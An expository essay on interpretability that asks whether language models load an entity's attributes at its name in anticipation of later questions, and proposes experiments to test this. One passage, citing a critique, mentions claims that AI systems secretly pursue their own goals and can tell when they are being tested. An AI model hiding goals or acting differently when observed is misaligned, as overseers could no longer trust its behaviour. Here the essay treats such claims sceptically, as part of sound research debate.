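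Each network contained two correct routes and a decoy. In the short version, the ordinary model's states shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route it didn't take as with the decoy. In the long version, the ratio was 1.45. This result is perhaps the closest parallel to a name with several loaded attributes, since the model retains information that its answer never uses. But the measure shows only that the model's states are statistically related to the unused route. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't change the information about that route to see whether it affects anything.

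### A known rhyme and an unknown question

When a model starts the second line of a couplet, the rhyme sound is already set, and the model will almost certainly need it. The words before the rhyme also have to lead up to it, so choosing the rhyme at the last moment could leave a line that no rhyming word can finish. When a model reads "Angela Merkel", no particular fact about her is almost certain to be needed, and the next words don't have to lead up to one. The text may go on to her birthplace, a summit or the weather. To be ready for any question, the model would have to load many attributes, most of which it would never use.

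Loading a fact in advance is also less useful if nothing before the answer depends on it. The words "mother tongue is" would be the same if Merkel spoke French. A model can usually look up her language at "is", if enough layers remain. But in a two-step question, a first step that finishes too late can leave too few layers for the second. Training should therefore favour pre-caching most for facts that often serve as intermediate steps, such as the country a city is in.

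Both preparation and the breadcrumbs hypothesis, which treats early loading as a by-product of predicting the next word, fit the selective loading that Rohweder and colleagues found. A city's country was usually readable at the city's name, but a country's currency was rarely readable at the country's name. Next-word prediction could produce this pattern because texts often continue "Lyon" with ", France" but seldom continue "Japan" with "yen". The attributes most strongly associated with a name are often useful both for predicting the next few words and for answering later questions, so finding them at the name doesn't show why training put them there.

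The rhyme studies show that some models can carry information forward to use in predicting a later word. They are only weak evidence that models load an entity's attributes for later use. The 13 models that go back to the rhyming word are no evidence against early loading of facts, because retrieving a sound from a word in the prompt is much easier than retrieving a birthplace from the weights.

### A test for facts about entities

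No published study appears to have used myopic training, or the method of Rofin and colleagues, on facts about entities. The experiment needed would test whether models load attributes at the name when those attributes are useless for predicting the next word but useful later. Researchers could train small models from scratch on texts about thousands of invented people with randomly assigned birthplaces and instruments. A few random words would follow each name, so that the attributes couldn't help predict them. Some texts would then ask for one of the attributes.

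Suppose a probe finds the birthplace at the name in an ordinary model when tested on people it wasn't trained on. The choice of filler words rules out breadcrumbs, leaving pre-caching and shared weights as possible explanations. To separate these, the researchers could train three more models. The first would be myopic, with the training signal cut at the hidden state. The second would use one set of weights up to the end of the name and a different set after it, as Rofin and colleagues did in their toy tasks. The third would combine both changes.

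| Training | Birthplace at the name if pre-caching put it there | Birthplace at the name if shared weights put it there |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes |
| Myopic | No | Yes |
| Separate weights | Yes | No |
| Myopic with separate weights | No | No |

If both causes contribute, either change alone might reduce the signal at the name without removing it. The researchers could also vary the share of texts that contain a question, from 1 to 50 percent. Pre-caching should weaken as questions become rarer, especially if loading takes up room that the model needs for other things. Adding two-step questions should strengthen pre-caching. In another version, some texts would mention the birthplace right after the name, as in "Anna of Rome". The birthplace would then help the model predict the next word, and the researchers could measure how much more the model loads.

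Researchers could also apply the Q score to existing models, which would take less computation than retraining. They could take the directions that represent a person's sport or mother tongue, remove them at the last entity token in ordinary texts, and compare the effects on the next word and on later ones. If removing the "German" direction at "kel" left the prediction of "'s" unchanged but made "German" less likely after "mother tongue is", the attribute would help predict the later word but not the next one in that text. The model might still have learned to load the attribute because "German" came right after the name in other training texts, and only retraining could rule that out.

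## Does early loading mean that the model anticipates a question?

Describing early loading as "the model loads the fact in case someone asks for it" combines three claims. The first is that "German" is in the hidden state at "Merkel" before any question appears. The second is that it is there because training rewarded its use later in the text. The third, implied by "in case", is that the model anticipates a question, meaning that it represents a possible question and loads "German" for that reason.

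| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Presence | A probe that finds the attribute for new people, or a swap of states that changes the answer |
| Training | A comparison with a model that had no training signal from later words, with shared weights ruled out |
| Anticipation | A representation of the possible question that changes what the model loads when researchers change it |

Finding "German" at the name doesn't establish the training claim, because next-word prediction or shared weights could also put it there. The model also may not use the information at that position to answer a later question. *Slot Machines* (2026) gave models lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and found that Bob's position also contained information about Alice. To test whether the model uses this copy, the researchers asked whether anyone in the list had a particular trait, and replaced the information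 at either Alice's position or Bob's with information from a list where Alice had a different trait. They conclude that the model doesn't use the copy at Bob's position for such questions, although the copy does support some inferences about how the characters relate. These traits came from the prompt, but a stored fact at a name could be just as irrelevant to the question we have in mind.

The training claim doesn't establish that a model anticipates a question. In Wu and colleagues' sine task, ordinary training produced models that calculate the sine of every number, even when they rarely need it. Whether they will need a given sine depends on later switches, which are random and unrelated to anything the models have read, so no hidden state could predict whether that sine will be useful. The models apply a fixed rule, which they learned because it helped often enough during training. Wu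 and colleagues describe pre-caching and breadcrumbs as "properties of the model architecture and the data considered as a whole", so finding pre-caching is little evidence of what a model represents as it reads a particular text.

A model might also anticipate a question even if training never rewarded it for loading that kind of fact early. For example, if a prompt announces a quiz on mother tongues, the model could load "German" at Merkel's name because it has learned to follow instructions in general.

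### Facts that a name triggers

Beckmann describes a form of recall that needs no representation of a question. When a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the output is

$$y = \sum_i x_i w_i$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of input feature i and $w_i$ is the row of weights for that feature. If the only active feature is "Angela Merkel", with strength 1, the output is her row, which might contain "German", "politician" and "Hamburg". The feature "merely acts as a trigger", and the content comes from the weights. Beckmann calls this feature recall. He contrasts it with feature combination, where many inputs jointly produce one output, as when an image model detects a circle from several edges.

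The distinction is less firm than it sounds, because the same multiplication fits both descriptions. Taken row by row, it retrieves what the weights associate with each input. Taken column by column, it checks how well the inputs match a pattern. Beckmann acknowledges this and suggests a measure that might separate the two:

$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight from input feature i to output feature k. A ratio near 1 means that one input dominates, which suggests recall, and a low ratio suggests combination.

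This would misclassify our example. If 1,000 German speakers each have an equally strong link to "German", the ratio for "German" is 0.001, even though each link is a clear case of recall. Beckmann mentions a variant that multiplies each weight by the current strength of its input. That would fix the problem, because Merkel would be the only one of the 1,000 active in a sentence about her. He has not yet applied either version to a trained model.

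Feature recall is compatible with both early loading, where Merkel's name alone triggers it, and on-demand retrieval, where her name combined with "mother tongue" does. In either case, the model doesn't need to represent a question that might come later.

Beckmann draws a comparison with dispositional (standing) and occurrent (active) beliefs, though he has yet to work it out in detail. On this view, early loading would turn a standing belief that Merkel speaks German into an active one whenever her name appears, even in a text about the weather. That seems too generous if "German" doesn't affect what the model then does, so an active belief should probably also require that the model use the fact. But even an active belief that Merkel speaks German would not be a belief that someone is about to ask about it.

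### What would count as representing a question

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw on accounts in which an internal state represents something only if it helps cause the relevant behaviour and the model exploits it in a way that explains the model's success. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.

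A representation of an expected question should be strong when a question about Merkel's language is likely and weak when a different question is likely. Changing it should also change whether the model loads "German".

### Making a question more likely

The simplest test is to vary how likely a question is and measure how strongly "German" appears at "kel". No published study appears to have done this for stored facts. Wu and colleagues varied how often their models needed a sine, but they trained a separate model for each setting, so their results show the effect of training, not how one model responds to different texts.

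The two prompts should use the same words to announce different questions. Otherwise, if "German" is stronger after "Welcome to our language quiz" than after a soup recipe, the word "language" may simply have made languages more active. One prompt could begin "I will ask for the first person's mother tongue and the second person's birthplace", and the other could swap "mother tongue" and "birthplace". Both would continue with "Angela Merkel" and then a second name. If the model loads facts for the question it expects, "German" should be stronger at "kel" in the first prompt and "Hamburg" in the second.

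The closest existing experiment concerns properties of a text. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that swapped France for China inside Claude. Claude read the same passage after two different questions. One asked it to predict the next word, and the other asked what part of speech that word would be. The experiment tracked which of the paper's word directions were active as Claude read the passage. In the paper's example, words such as "adjective" appeared at three positions after the part-of-speech question and at none after the next-word question. Claude answered the next-word question with an adjective and the part-of-speech question with the correct label.

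They found a similar effect with line lengths. When Claude had to continue a passage with lines of the same width, no number words appeared in the directions. When it had to report the line length, number words appeared at 20 positions in one passage, and at more when it had to give the number's first letter. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the reported length from "46" to "65" and the letter from "F" to "S". The same change did not move the line breaks when Claude continued the passage.

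So a question can change what a model makes available while it reads. But Claude had already read the question in these experiments, so it was responding to a known request, much as a model does when "mother tongue" comes before "Merkel". Claude also had the information in the other condition, since it needed to track line length to break lines in the right place. The question therefore seems to have changed the form in which that information was available. Researchers running the Merkel test would need several kinds of readout to avoid mistaking such a change for loading.

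### Ruling a question out

If a model loads "German" because a question might follow, it should load it less when the context makes the question impossible. Nobody seems to have tested this with stored facts either, and the experiments on Claude suggest that such a test would be difficult, because merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. The researchers told Claude to copy a sentence while either thinking about an unrelated concept, such as citrus fruits, or ignoring it. With no instruction about the concept, it almost never appeared in the word directions. It appeared in a substantial share of trials when Claude was told to think about it, and less often, but still sometimes, when Claude was told to ignore it.

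A prompt such as "I won't ask about Merkel's mother tongue" could therefore make "German" more active. A better prompt would rule out the question without mentioning it, for example by asking the model only to copy a list of names or count their letters. If "German" were just as active at "kel" during copying as before a quiz, its activation would not depend on expecting a question. If it were less active, the result would be harder to interpret, because copying may reduce all processing that the task doesn't require, including whatever helps the model predict the next word of ordinary text.

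### Changing the expected question directly

The strongest test would change the model's representation of the upcoming question without changing the text. Using the announcements above, researchers could look for a direction that distinguishes prompts where the next question is about language from those where it is about birthplace. They could derive it from other people's names, add it to the states before Merkel's name in a neutral prompt, and check whether "German" becomes stronger at "kel" while "Hamburg" does not. They would also have to show that the direction doesn't simply contain "German" or the general idea of languages. To do so, they could test whether it makes the model load "French" at a French speaker's name, and whether it also strengthens languages at words unrelated to people, which would suggest a general association.

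No one appears to have done this experiment for facts about entities. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a related experiment that changed training instead. A model was trained to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without an interruption, and representations of words such as "honest" and "ethical" became active. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement.

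This is good evidence that training a model to answer a possible question can change its states even when nobody asks the question. That makes it relevant to the training claim, although the new states could also be a by-product of weights the model uses across situations. It doesn't show that the model represented an interruption as likely, because training could have linked the situation directly to "honest", just as it links Merkel to "German".

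### How papers word their findings

Geva and colleagues write that the final position "queries" the enriched entity. In a transformer, a query is the vector used to compute how much attention a position gives to other positions. The evidence, including Chughtai and colleagues' results for Pythia 2.8B, doesn't support the stronger reading that the final position requests one particular fact.

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models "do not intentionally prepare information for the future to a significant extent". Their experiment compared the losses of models trained in different ways, and even a much larger difference would not have shown intention. Their formal definitions do not rely on the idea of intention, and they put "deliberately" and "unintentionally" in quotation marks when they introduce the two hypotheses informally.

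*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes certain representations as "poised to be spoken about, should the occasion arise". The phrase refers to the same word directions, which the researchers defined by their average effect on the output. The researchers added the direction for "lightning" while the model read a user's message. The model reported lightning when asked about an injected thought, and did not write the word earlier in its reply. "Poised" describes such a state fairly well if it means a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, rather than a representation of a future question.

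Beckmann and Queloz write that recall at the entity makes a fact "available for upcoming residual streams that might need it", where a residual stream is the running hidden state at one position. This is accurate if it means that later positions can read the fact. But the fact being available to them doesn't show that the model recalled it so that they could use it.

Hochman and colleagues use more neutral terms. They define an attribute computation path as a set of layers "after which the model correctly predicts the target attribute". The definition doesn't go beyond the result, but the name slightly overstates it, because such a path may produce only Merkel's identity, not the attribute itself.

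### Should we describe models as expecting things?

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to this kind of naming in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Programmers would call a routine "UNDERSTAND" because they hoped it would understand something, and the name made the program look more capable than it was. He suggested renaming the routine "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented understanding. Similarly, if researchers call a direction "expected question", they should be able to rename it "direction 34" and still show that it tracks likely questions and controls which facts the model loads.

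Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common human-like descriptions are in computer science abstracts. They replaced the name of a system with a blank and used a language model to compare how well human and non-human pronouns fit:

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

An abstract counted as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero. Among abstracts about large language models, the share rose from just over 40 percent in January 2023 to 48 percent in December 2024. In a separate collection of language-processing papers, interpretability was among the topics with the highest rates. These rates show that such wording is common, but they don't measure whether it has misled anyone. Ibrahim and Cheng argue that researchers rely too heavily on comparisons with people, but they don't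 want to ban such wording, because those comparisons have also led to useful methods.

The critique in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the problem with "in case". The paper compares claims that AI systems secretly pursue their own goals with exaggerated claims from the 1970s about apes learning language. One of its examples is a study that found that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and described the models as knowing when they are being tested. The paper compares this to saying that an image classifier knows whether its computer is indoors because it can recognise indoor scenes. Similarly, a probe at "kel" that distinguishes quizzes from recipes would not show that the model expects a question about Merkel, let alone that it loads "German" because it expects one.

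They accept that it may be reasonable to treat states that function like human intentions as intentions, but they object to using such language when simpler explanations fit the evidence. A stored association is a simpler explanation for early loading, and so far it accounts for the results.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers the best-known defence of intentional language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that we adopt his "intentional stance" when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. For example, saying that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen is often an easier way to predict its next move than working through its code. Freire and colleagues treat the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what the program is really like. Dennett himself went further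 in *True Believers* (1981), arguing that a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense.

The tests above matter on Dennett's view too, because they can show whether "the model expects a question about her language" predicts anything that "the name Merkel triggers German" does not. If the model loads the same facts before a quiz, a recipe and a list to copy, talk of expectation adds no predictions, and Dennett's argument gives us no reason to use it. If the loaded facts instead matched the announced question across many new phrasings, the intentional description would be shorter and more useful than a list of separate associations.

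Freire and colleagues would still disagree with a follower of Dennett about what a positive result means. They hold that a useful intentional description doesn't show that a system has intentions, and that this further claim would need separate support. A follower of Dennett would reply that reliable prediction across varied cases is that support. The accounts of representation that Beckmann and Queloz discuss fall somewhere between these positions, because they also require evidence about the internal cause.

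The training claim relies less on mental terms. We can say that the heart is for pumping blood, because natural selection preserved hearts that did so, without implying that the heart has a purpose in mind. Beckmann and Queloz report a similar argument that training is a form of selection that can give a model's internal states functions. If training put "German" at the name because it helped with later predictions, we could literally say that it is there for later use. "In case someone asks" would still be misleading, because it suggests that the model considers the possibility each time.

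### Early inferences in human readers

Psychologists have a similar dispute about reading, so people don't provide a clear example of anticipation to compare models with. In *Inference During Reading* (1992), McKoon and Ratcliff argued that readers automatically draw only those inferences that connect nearby parts of a text or rest on readily available knowledge, and that further inferences depend on the reader's goals or strategies. In *Constructing Inferences During Narrative Text Comprehension* (1994), Graesser, Singer and Trabasso argued instead that readers routinely work out why events happen and what characters want, even when neighbouring sentences make sense without these inferences.

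When a story says that an actress fell from the fourteenth floor, readers may infer at once that she died, or only when a later sentence makes it matter. In earlier experiments, McKoon and Ratcliff showed readers the word "dead" after such a story and asked whether it had appeared in the text. Difficulty rejecting the word suggests that readers had already inferred something about her death. But the test word itself could also prompt the inference, just as a question can prompt a lookup in a model. With a model, researchers can instead examine the state at a name before any question has influenced it.

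Even when a reader clearly makes an inference early, that doesn't show they intended to prepare for anything. One person may think of "German" on reading "Merkel" because the two are strongly associated, and another because a teacher has announced a quiz on politicians' languages. To tell these causes apart, a psychologist could announce a quiz on birthplaces instead and see whether "German" still comes to mind as readily.
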